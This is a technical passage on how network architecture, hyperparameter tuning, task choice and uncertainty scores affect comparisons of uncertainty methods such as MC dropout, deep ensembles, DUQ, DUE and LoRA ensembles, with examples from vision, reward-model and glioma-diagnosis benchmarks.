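| Learning rate | Rescale as a starting value, then retune |

The Wide ResNet in the DUE paper has dropout inside its residual blocks. A standard ResNet-18 has no dropout, so the experimenter has to choose where to add it. The rate needs retuning because width changes the spread. In the earlier example of a linear output of 2, if $k$ units contribute equally, the variance is

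$$\frac{4p}{(1-p)\,k}.$$

Doubling the number of units halves the variance. Restoring the original variance requires doubling $p/(1-p)$, which raises a dropout rate of 0.1 to about 0.18. Training also changes the weights, so the new rate is only a first guess.

On a network without residual connections, such as VGG-19, DUE is effectively a different method. In residual networks, DUE's bounds on how much distances can change depend on depth. If each of $L$ residual blocks computes $x + g(x)$ and $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $c$, the blocks together multiply distances by between $(1-c)^L$ and $(1+c)^L$. With $c = 0.5$, the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 allow factors from 0.004 to 26, and the twelve blocks of the Wide ResNet allow factors from 0.0002 to 130. Keeping the upper limit at 26 in the deeper network requires $c = 0.31$, while keeping the lower limit at 0.004 requires $c =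 0.37$, so no single value of $c$ preserves both limits.

Normalisation matters too, because DUE bounds each layer separately, not the whole block. If a block contains two convolutions and two batch normalisations, each with a bound of 3, then $g$ can stretch distances by up to $3^4 = 81$. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation computed for each input. DUE's formula for batch normalisation uses a variance estimated from the training data, so it doesn't apply to layer normalisation.

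Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a bound of 0.95 in small fully connected networks and 3 in the Wide ResNet. Three later studies ran DUE on a ResNet-18 with bounds of 2, 4 and 9, so the rule for choosing the bound can affect its value as much as the network does. For a new architecture, it is better to find the value again using the DUE paper's rule, which is to take the lowest bound that doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

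DUQ's kernel divides the squared distance by $n$, the number of coordinates in each class centre. If every coordinate differs from the centre by a similar amount, increasing $n$ doesn't change the kernel value, so the length scale can stay the same. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found 0.1 best for both $n = 256$ and $n = 512$, on different datasets. Without the division, the length scale would have to grow with $\sqrt n$, so going from 512 to 2,048 coordinates would double it. Even with the division, the length scale may need to change, because the typical size of a coordinate may differ between architectures. Lahlou and colleagues used 0.1 on a ResNet-18 and 0.2 on a ResNet-50.

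The penalty weight can also depend on image size. Many pretrained vision networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. If the output were equally sensitive to every number at both sizes, the gradient would be seven times as long for the larger image, but DUQ's penalty would still pull its length towards 1.

DUE avoids most of this work for its own length scale because it computes a starting value from the new features and then adjusts it during training.

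A common rule for stochastic gradient descent is to scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps per epoch, so doubling the rate, for example from 0.1 to 0.2, keeps the total change in the weights per epoch about the same. The rule fails for very large batches, and Adam often needs a smaller adjustment. DUQ also updates its class centres once per step, using a moving average. If the batch is four times as large, a decay of 0.999 should become $0.999^4 \approx 0.996$ so that the average covers about the same number of epochs.

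Width works in the opposite direction. Suppose an output is the sum of $k$ activations $h_j$, each multiplied by a weight. One gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its activation, so the output changes in proportion to $\sum_j h_j^2$, which grows with $k$. Doubling the width therefore suggests halving the learning rate for that layer. Other layers follow different rules, and batch normalisation changes those rules. The Wide ResNet has more final features than the ResNet-18 (640 against 512), yet its recipe starts from twice the learning rate. Experimenters can use scaling rules to decide where to centre a learning-rate search, but they still need to run the search. DUE adds a complication because its single learning rate also trains the Gaussian process, whose size hasn't changed. Using separate rates avoids this.

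### A design for comparing methods across networks

To separate the effect of the method from that of the network, the experimenter has to train every network with every method. Each combination needs its own hyperparameter search, with the same budget for all. Each also needs a control, a single softmax network trained with the same recipe, to separate the effect of the method from that of its training recipe. Postels and colleagues' study lacked this control for DUQ. For MC dropout, the experimenter can get the control without training another network, by switching dropout off in the trained one.

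Suppose each search tries 20 settings and the experimenter then trains the best one from five new seeds. The computation, counted in training runs of one ordinary network, is about 25 runs for MC dropout, 26 for DUE, 88 for DUQ and 45 for an ensemble of five tuned on single networks. The ensemble's members serve as its control, and the controls for DUE and DUQ add ten runs. The total is a little under 200 runs per architecture. Halving the number of settings would cut this by about a third. In the earlier example, where scores varied by 0.01 between settings, it would lower the expected best validation score by only about 0.003. Cutting the search is therefore a better way to save computation than leaving some cells empty.

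Five seeds may still be too few. If the AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.008, the difference between two methods with five runs each has a standard error of 0.005, so a gap of 0.009 could be due to chance. Twenty runs each would halve the standard error. Showing that a gap is larger on one network than on another is harder because it involves four averages. With five runs for each method on each network, the standard error is about 0.007.

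A comparison should report the differences between methods within each network, because averaging all of a method's runs can reverse the ranking when the methods' runs are split differently across networks. In this made-up example, method A takes more computation, so the experimenter ran it mostly on the small network.

| | Small network | Large network | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.91 (four runs) | 0.96 (one run) | 0.92 |
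| Method B | 0.90 (one run) | 0.95 (four runs) | 0.94 |

Method A is better by 0.01 on each network, but method B is better by 0.02 in the pooled average, mostly because B ran more often on the large network.

AUROC differences should also be read against the single network's score, because AUROC can't exceed 1. The ensemble closed 29% of the gap between the single network's AUROC and 1 on the ResNet-18, and 51% on the Wide ResNet. DUQ closed 22% of the gap on the ResNet-18 and 12% on the Wide ResNet. The ensemble's advantage over the single network therefore grew by more than the raw differences suggest, while DUQ's shrank.

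Current benchmarks don't usually test every network on every dataset. Hofman and colleagues give all methods the same base network within a task, but use a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a two-layer network for tabular data. When the ranking of the methods changes between tasks, the cause could be the data or the network. Hofman and colleagues warn that the ranking may change considerably from one dataset or kind of data to another.

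### Members that share pretraining

Many users now start from a pretrained network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. Changing the architecture then also means changing the pretraining data and the features. The members of a fine-tuned ensemble also usually start from the same pretrained weights. *Asymmetric Duos* notes that such members tend to settle in the same basin of the loss, so they lack the diversity that makes ensembles useful.

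*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) measures how much variation can be missed when fine-tuned models all start from the same pretrained model. The experimenters pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuned each on the same task. The models had similar pretraining losses, but their accuracy on a test of generalisation differed by a factor of seven. Accuracy on data like the fine-tuning set didn't predict which models would generalise. The experimenters then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with fourteen seeds each. The fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed, except for models on the boundary between generalising and failing.

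An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model measures only the variation between fine-tuning seeds, which is smaller than the variation between pretrained models. If the variance of a prediction is 0.09 between pretrained models and 0.01 between seeds, the total is 0.10, but the ensemble would show only 0.01. Pretraining 278 models is presumably practical only if they are small, so the ratio may differ for large language models.

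Results are similar for reward models, which are language models trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares reward models that do and don't share a pretraining seed. Given sixteen answers, two models with different pretraining seeds scored different ones highest more than half the time, while models with the same seed agreed much more. When one model overrated the answer it scored highest, others with the same pretraining seed overrated it too. An ensemble of models that share a pretraining seed could therefore be confident in an answer that all its members overrate for the same reason.

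Ensemble members share the most when the experimenter freezes the pretrained network and trains only a set of small output layers, or heads. According to *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), training can guide such heads towards similar decisions because they receive the same features, labels and loss. If the heads are linear and trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so every head would reach the same weights if training ran to the end. Disagreement between the heads would then measure how far training was from finishing.

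*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) is more favourable about its ensemble of ten linear reward heads on a frozen language model, Gemma-2B, with only 20,480 trainable weights in total. It concludes that the heads' disagreement reflects meaningful variation in learned preferences rather than superficial noise. This doesn't contradict the argument about fully trained heads, since heads can still disagree usefully if training stops early. But the amount of disagreement would then depend on the starting weights and the number of training steps, so both would need tuning.

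### Ensembles and dropout on small added weights

Keeping five separate language models in memory is often impossible. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, proposed an ensemble that shares nearly all its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 8$, the correction has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. Each ensemble member has its own $A$ and $B$, together called an adapter. Wang and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy and uncertainty estimates. MC dropout can use one adapter by randomly dropping some of the adapter's inputs during training and prediction.

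Both methods vary only what fine-tuning added. In the usual setup, $B$ starts at zero, so before training every adapter leaves the model unchanged and all members agree on every input. Epistemic uncertainty should be highest at this point, however, because the model has seen no examples of the new task. The number of training steps therefore affects the members' disagreement as well as their accuracy.

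In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles of ten adapters, MC dropout with a rate of 0.1 and ten passes, and methods designed for LoRA. They used Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and averaged over four seeds. On a small training set for Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the Bayesian methods as a group had better uncertainty scores than a single adapter. With more training data, all the methods performed similarly.

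Part of the difficulty is that models have little left to learn from many standard datasets. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but from 67.3% to 96.6% on a new task of matching graphs to equations. On another standard set of questions, a single adapter with temperature scaling was competitive at every model size with the two recent LoRA methods shown. Comparisons of language models therefore need temperature scaling as much as comparisons of image classifiers do.

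The ranking changed when the methods were used to choose which graph examples to label. The deep ensemble did well, and MC dropout performed about as well as BLoB, which learns a Gaussian distribution over adapter weights. BLoB had done better than MC dropout in the ordinary calibration tests. Samplawski and colleagues still consider BLoB and two other LoRA methods the most promising overall, partly because these methods often beat deep ensembles with less training. The team developed one of the three methods.

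They copied each method's settings from its original implementation, so they used a dropout rate of 0.1 for every model size. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same two baselines, with ten adapters and a dropout rate of 0.1 taken from the *Gym*'s implementation. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) also trains its LoRA models with a shared recipe and uses ten samples. Shared settings make the papers easier to compare, but they don't show how well MC dropout would perform with a rate tuned for each model.

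Training time and memory use don't transfer reliably between papers either. In the *Gym*, one training run usually takes 5 to 20 minutes, and an ensemble needs no more memory for prediction than MC dropout because the passes run one after another. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) lists MC dropout at about four times the training time of one adapter and deep ensembles at about three times. Ordinary MC dropout trains only one network, so the fourfold figure must come from a different way of training or counting. The paper also lists ensembles at about three times the peak memory, which they wouldn't need if their members were trained one after another.

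*RewardUQ* (2026) comes closer to the full grid. It compares four kinds of reward model: an ensemble of adapters, an ensemble of small heads on a frozen network, MC dropout before the last layer, and a Bayesian linear layer on frozen features. It runs a separate search for each method and tests several training sets and model sizes. Its score rewards confident correct preferences and penalises confident wrong ones.

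No method was best throughout, and the ranking depended on the starting model. When the methods started from a general-purpose Qwen3 model, the adapter ensemble and MC dropout did better than the two methods with frozen features. Those two improved considerably when they started from a version of Qwen3 already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. This makes sense because they can't change the features, so they depend on the starting model already having suitable ones. With the fine-tuned model, the Bayesian linear layer did best in most settings. *RewardUQ* concludes that model size and starting weights had the most meaningful effect on performance.

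The grid has gaps, however, because the adapter ensemble and MC dropout ran only on models with up to 4 billion weights, while the other two methods ran on general-purpose models with up to 32 billion. Averaging over all sizes would therefore cause the same problem as in the pooling example. The MC dropout model also used a different training loss, so its results don't isolate the effect of dropout.

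In a head ensemble, the training loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding a constant to all of one head's rewards doesn't change the loss. One head may give two answers rewards of 1 and 0, and another 6 and 5. Both prefer the first answer by the same amount, but their rewards for each answer differ by 5, so the measured disagreement is large. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, and another that keeps each head near its own random starting weights to preserve diversity. The strength of the second penalty is set by hand and partly determines how much the heads disagree, so it needs tuning for each network.

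Neither benchmark includes DUQ or DUE. DUQ would be hard to apply to free text, because a language model chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 entries. With one DUQ class per entry, and features and centres of length 512, the class matrices alone would have 26 billion weights. DUQ could still work for multiple-choice questions. For free text, Hofman and colleagues sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ, which captures total uncertainty.

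### Less disagreement in larger networks

Disagreement may also shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with a case that can be worked out exactly. Suppose four networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits. Now group them into two pairs, each with one network of either kind, and average within the pairs. Both pairs predict 0.5, so the mutual information between pairs is zero. In general,

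$$I_{\text{all networks}} = I_{\text{between groups}} + \text{average } I_{\text{within groups}}.$$

As the groups get larger, their averages become more alike, and more of the disagreement is between members of the same group. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group because its layers average over many units. Several wide networks could then agree even though each contains a variety of possible answers.

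Kirsch tested explicit groups by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information on SVHN shrank and the AUROC slowly fell. Part of this change could be due to the falling number of groups. A test on a one-dimensional curve avoided this problem by keeping ten groups and increasing their size from 1 to 64, and the disagreement still shrank.

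Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, varying the width of the individual networks. Wider networks disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while their accuracy stayed about the same and their AUROC for detecting FashionMNIST rose slightly. Since the ranking of images by disagreement didn't get worse, the result is mainly a warning against using one uncertainty threshold for networks of different sizes. However, Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found a clear fall in OOD detection with similar networks on CIFAR-10, so the ranking can get worse in some cases.

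The explanation remains a hypothesis. Kirsch connects it to neural tangent kernel theory, which describes extremely wide networks and, under certain conditions, predicts that they all learn the same function. Away from the data, however, such networks can still disagree because they started from different random functions. As further evidence, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network and recovered much of the disagreement of a trained ensemble. But the procedure selected the smaller networks partly for being different, which would itself produce some disagreement. They were also worse than the original wide network at detecting unfamiliar images by entropy.

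Kirsch's experiments cover small networks and vision models, not language models. *RewardUQ* found diminishing returns from larger reward models and attributes them to overconfidence. This is compatible with ensemble members disagreeing less as models grow, but doesn't establish it. A direct test would fine-tune ensembles from several sizes of one model family, retune each size, and report both the average mutual information and the AUROC.

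## How the choice of task and score changes the ranking

Even if every method uses the same well-tuned network, the ranking can change with the task and with the score used to represent each method's uncertainty. Three benchmarks tested many methods on several tasks, and in all three the ranking depended on the task.

### Nineteen methods and thirteen tasks

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh re-implemented nineteen methods, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and DUQ but not DUE. On ImageNet, every method started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained for 50 epochs. They searched separately for each method's best hyperparameters and stopping point on validation data, a step the UCI comparisons lacked, then ran the best settings with five seeds. DUQ had memory and stability problems on ImageNet, so they ran it only on CIFAR-10, with a Wide ResNet.

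The comparison was still unequal in one respect. A method that makes several predictions, such as an ensemble, can turn them into a single uncertainty score in many ways. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen and used whichever worked best, whereas DUQ has only one score. Picking the best of the fourteen should help less than picking the best of fourteen independent scores would, because they come from the same networks and resemble one another.

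On ImageNet, most methods scored within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary single network at detecting their own errors. They differed just as little on selective prediction, but much more on detecting ImageNet photos altered by blur, noise and similar corruptions. Mahalanobis, the best method on that task, measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. But its detector had been trained on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one step stronger. On unaltered photos, Mahalanobis barely separated right predictions from wrong ones.

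The order of the methods also depended on the dataset. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. The network changed along with the data, so the data may not be the only cause. Either way, DUQ's results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of how it would rank on ImageNet.

### One network against ten on ImageNet

In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 20 epochs, with three seeds. They mostly took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it. The deep ensemble has ten members, and MC dropout uses a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 forward passes. In the table, selective prediction is measured by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, and the other columns are AUROCs.

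| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

Only six of the 23 other methods beat the single network at selective prediction, and the best of them, the deep ensemble, led it by just 0.008. Part of that lead may come from more accurate predictions, because the area used as the score isn't rescaled for accuracy. The ensemble's lead was 0.041 on far OOD data and 0.006 on near OOD data.

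Temperature scaling (second row) changes neither the network's weights nor its predicted classes, so its effect on all three scores must come from reordering the images by uncertainty. The new order was worse for rejecting errors but better for detecting unfamiliar images. The single scaled network closed more than half of the ten-network ensemble's lead on far OOD data and scored higher than the ensemble on near OOD data.

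Two settings may have hurt the other methods' results. All ten ensemble members started from the same pretrained weights, and MC dropout used an untuned dropout rate of 0.5, ten times the rate an earlier ImageNet study had settled on.

This benchmark has no ImageNet score for DUQ and no scores at all for DUE, which Hofman and colleagues list among the methods their library does not yet implement. On CIFAR-10, DUQ was slightly worse than the single network at selective prediction (0.992 against 0.993), and the ensemble again beat both (0.997).

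### The best possible score for each task

Some of this disagreement would remain even if every method estimated uncertainty perfectly. Suppose annotators split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one photo, and a network also predicts 50% for each. Its expected log loss is 0.69 nats, but no model could do better, so its regret is zero. On a second photo, every annotator says "cat" and the network gives "cat" 55%. Its loss is 0.60 nats, all of it regret. Selective prediction should reject the first photo before the second because the expected loss is higher, but someone looking for predictions that a better model could improve should pick the second.

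Paplhám and colleagues set out the ideal score for each of the usual tasks.

| Task | Ideal score for an input |
|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Expected loss of the current prediction |
| Finding regret | That loss minus the loss of the best possible prediction |
| OOD detection | How common the input is in the unfamiliar data, divided by how common it is in the familiar data |
| Active learning, one label at a time | How much a label for this input would lower the retrained model's average loss on all inputs |

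The ratio for OOD detection doesn't depend on the labels or the model. If a network trained on photos of cats also classifies drawings of cats perfectly, its regret on the drawings is zero, but an OOD test still counts it as an error if the network doesn't flag them. The regret also shrinks with more training data, while the ratio stays the same.

Even a perfect estimate of regret can fail an active learning test, because active learning depends on how much a label improves the model's predictions on other inputs. An unusual image may have a very high regret, but labelling it helps little if no other images resemble it. Paplhám and colleagues could test this directly on DCIC, a collection of image datasets with several human labels per image. Choosing images by their true regret gave slightly lower accuracy than choosing at random on the typical dataset, and 4% lower when each training image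 came with a single label.

To see how much the ideal scores differ between tasks, they built a one-dimensional regression problem with a known true curve, noise level and density of training data. For each task, they marked the 20% of inputs with the highest ideal scores. Of the inputs marked for selective prediction or regret, 26% were marked for both. The overlap between selective prediction and either OOD detection or active learning was at most 1%.

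### Regret measured with repeated labels

On real photos, where the annotators' votes stand in for the true probabilities $p$, the regret of a prediction $q$ under log loss is

$$E = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Paplhám and colleagues rejected images in order of a method's epistemic estimate and averaged the regret of the remaining images at each stage. They then took the area under the resulting curve and rescaled it so that 0 means a perfect order and 1 means a random one.

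They compared fourteen methods, most of them from the *probly* benchmark, on CIFAR-10H using ResNet-18 networks and three seeds. The ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by near OOD detection and 0.04 with the ranking by far OOD detection. Random variation between seeds can't explain these low correlations, because the regret rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93. The table shows five of the methods, with their ranks in brackets. An evidential network is a single network trained to output a distribution over class probabilities.

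| Method | Near OOD, AUROC | Far OOD, AUROC | Regret, rescaled area | Regret, area before rescaling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.478 (8) | 0.136 (3) | 95.9% |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.834 (8) | 0.874 (8) | 0.540 (10) | 0.197 (9) | 94.9% |
| MC dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.837 (7) | 0.893 (5) | 0.557 (12) | 0.228 (11) | 93.4% |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.852 (11) | 0.370 (3) | 0.122 (2) | 94.6% |
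| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 0.153 (1) | 0.814 (14) | 90.3% |

The deep ensemble is first or second at OOD detection but eighth at ordering images by regret. SNGP, which resembles DUE, does the reverse.

The evidential network ranks first for ordering inputs by regret, but its regret is also the largest, six times the ensemble's before rescaling. Severe underconfidence could explain both results. When all annotators agree on "cat", the regret is minus the log of the probability the network gives to "cat", so it is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9. If most of the regret comes from underconfidence, the network's confidence predicts it well. The ensemble is still the better choice for predictions with little avoidable error.

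The low correlations are also imprecise. With only fourteen methods, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.65, by a rough calculation. Results on other datasets vary. The median correlation between regret and OOD rankings was 0.21 on the five DCIC datasets with stable regret rankings. On APPA-REAL, where the task is to guess how old a person looks, it was 0.64 for near and 0.47 for far OOD data. So the two rankings are related on some data, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

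Selective prediction was a much better substitute, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. About 69% of the networks' expected loss there was regret, so ordering images by total loss gave nearly the same result as ordering them by regret. The agreement can weaken when most of the loss is aleatoric. On one set of tree photos, networks trained on the full distribution of votes had a regret share of 23%, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

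The study used three seeds for most datasets and one architecture per dataset, so a different backbone might change the ranking. The regret it measures also includes error from an unsuitable model family or incomplete training, which more data might not remove. On CIFAR-10, though, average regret fell from 2.19 with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000. The fourteen methods don't include DUQ or DUE, so neither has been ranked by regret yet.

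### Dropout at two rates

The two MC dropout rows differ in both the dropout rate and when dropout was added, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rate. For the rate of 0.1, Paplhám and colleagues inserted dropout before the last layer of an already trained network. For the rate of 0.5, they trained the network with dropout, which may be why it is less accurate.

Which version looks better depends on the task. The higher rate did better by 0.019 on far OOD data, and the lower rate did better by 0.017 on regret. Both gaps are about as large as the spread between seeds, so neither is conclusive.

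Measuring regret by classification error instead of log loss reverses the order of the two dropout rates and widens the gap between them. The rate of 0.5 had a rescaled area of 0.726, and the rate of 0.1 had 0.868, which is not far from a random order. The epistemic estimate that matches this loss is zero whenever all passes favour the same class. Light dropout in the last layer rarely changes the favoured class, so many images tie at zero.

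The choice of loss also changes the overall ranking. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 90% and a model predicts 55%. Its regret is 0.29 under log loss but zero under classification error, because it picks the most likely class. Across the fourteen methods, regret rankings under different losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44.

### Which number represents a method

An ensemble or a dropout network can give several epistemic uncertainty scores for the same input. Mutual information is the usual choice, but squared error and classification error can also be used to split total uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Suppose two networks give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.09 bits using mutual information, 0.045 using squared error, and zero using classification error, because both networks favour the same class.

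Hofman and colleagues swapped these measures while keeping the trained networks the same. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.901 with mutual information, 0.893 with squared error and 0.799 with classification error. For MC dropout, the scores were 0.838, 0.816 and 0.608. The ensemble's lead therefore tripled, from 0.063 with mutual information to 0.191 with classification error. The choice of measure hardly affected selective prediction.

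A more elaborate score can also improve on mutual information. The credal wrapper, another method in the benchmark, reuses the ensemble's ten trained networks. It records the lowest and highest probability that any network gives to each class. Its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all distributions within those limits. On CIFAR-10 this raised the far OOD AUROC from the ensemble's 0.928 to 0.952, a larger gain than the 0.016 from replacing one network with an ensemble of ten.

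Papers with a "deep ensemble" baseline may therefore be testing different scores. The DUE paper scored its ensembles by the entropy of the averaged prediction, the same score it used for DUE, while Hofman and colleagues used mutual information. The choice may matter little on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks scored 0.941 by entropy in the DUQ paper and 0.948 by mutual information in the *probly* benchmark, though the training recipes differed.

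The *probly* benchmark scores ensembles and MC dropout by total uncertainty for rejecting predictions and by mutual information for detecting OOD data, but it uses DUQ's kernel value for both tasks. That value mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so it suits selective prediction better than OOD detection.

In active learning, the choice of score can completely reverse a ranking. The table shows accuracy averaged over the rounds on RandomRBF, a synthetic tabular dataset with five classes.

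| Method | Choosing by epistemic uncertainty | Choosing by total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.857 |
| MC dropout | 0.655 | 0.822 |

DUQ ranks first in one column and last in the other. An ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples reached 0.875, better than any of them. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are especially useful.

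Total uncertainty can detect regret even better than epistemic uncertainty, which is meant for that purpose. When Paplhám and colleagues scored the ensemble by total uncertainty, its rescaled area under log loss improved from 0.478 to 0.450. For regret in classification error, it improved from 0.347 to 0.066, which moved the ensemble from sixth place to first even when the other methods also used total uncertainty. CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous images, so uncertainty of either kind usually indicates avoidable error. Total uncertainty might do worse on a dataset with more label noise.

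Mucsányi and colleagues similarly found that the best scores for OOD detection were often not based on disagreement. The best ensemble-type method was a shared network with several output layers, but it performed only at the level of a single network when scored by mutual information instead of its best score.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

Mucsányi and colleagues found few images that were high on one of the epistemic and aleatoric parts and low on the other, though we might expect many if the two parts measured different things. On ImageNet, the two parts of the entropy split had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that provide both. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. They conclude that the split fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

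Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and the networks learn them less well. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and the output of an ordinary network, which suggests building the two estimates separately instead of splitting one total.

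Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities may themselves be strongly correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the unavoidable loss and the regret had a rank correlation of 0.87. On the same images, the deep ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.77, and MC dropout's had 0.81 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 0.89 at 0.5. By this standard, the estimates are about as correlated as they should be. The objection is weaker for ImageNet if the estimated correlation of 0.45 is right, but that estimate uses the models' own epistemic scores instead of measured regret.

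A more direct test is whether using both estimates improves decisions. Paplhám and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of each method's two estimates that kept the most images while limiting both total loss and regret. On the two datasets where loss and regret clearly differed, the typical method's best sum came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its better single score, even though they chose the weights on the test set, which favours the sum. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the split has failed, but the split was of little practical use where it had the best chance to help.

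### MC dropout and ensembles for brain tumours

Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, compared MC dropout, a deep ensemble, and an ensemble of dropout networks. Gliomas are brain tumours whose treatment depends on their grade and on certain genetic changes. The researchers used each method to estimate the uncertainty of a network that outlines the tumour on MRI scans and predicts its grade and two genetic markers. They trained on 1,466 cases and tested on 236 from separate collections.

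Uncertainty helped detect errors on all tasks, but no method was consistently best across tasks and measures. Ensembles were about as useful as MC dropout. Moderate dropout rates gave the best-calibrated probabilities, so a comparison at one arbitrary rate could have made MC dropout look worse than it is. Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts did not consistently improve error detection over using the total uncertainty.

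The test set is small, so we can't be sure this is a tie. If a network got 35 of the 236 cases wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting those errors would have a standard error of almost 0.05. We could easily miss a real advantage of a few hundredths for one method.

When a network outlines a tumour, it gives an uncertainty for every point in the scan, but a doctor needs one for the patient. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues compared four ways of combining the points, including averages over the whole brain and over the predicted tumour only. These can rank patients differently. If the uncertainty is 0.5 inside the tumour and zero elsewhere, the average over the tumour is 0.5 for every patient, but the average over the brain is 0.005 when the tumour fills 1% of it and 0.05 when it fills 10%. If patients were chosen for review by their average over the brain, those with large tumours would be chosen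 first, even if the network outlined small tumours no better.
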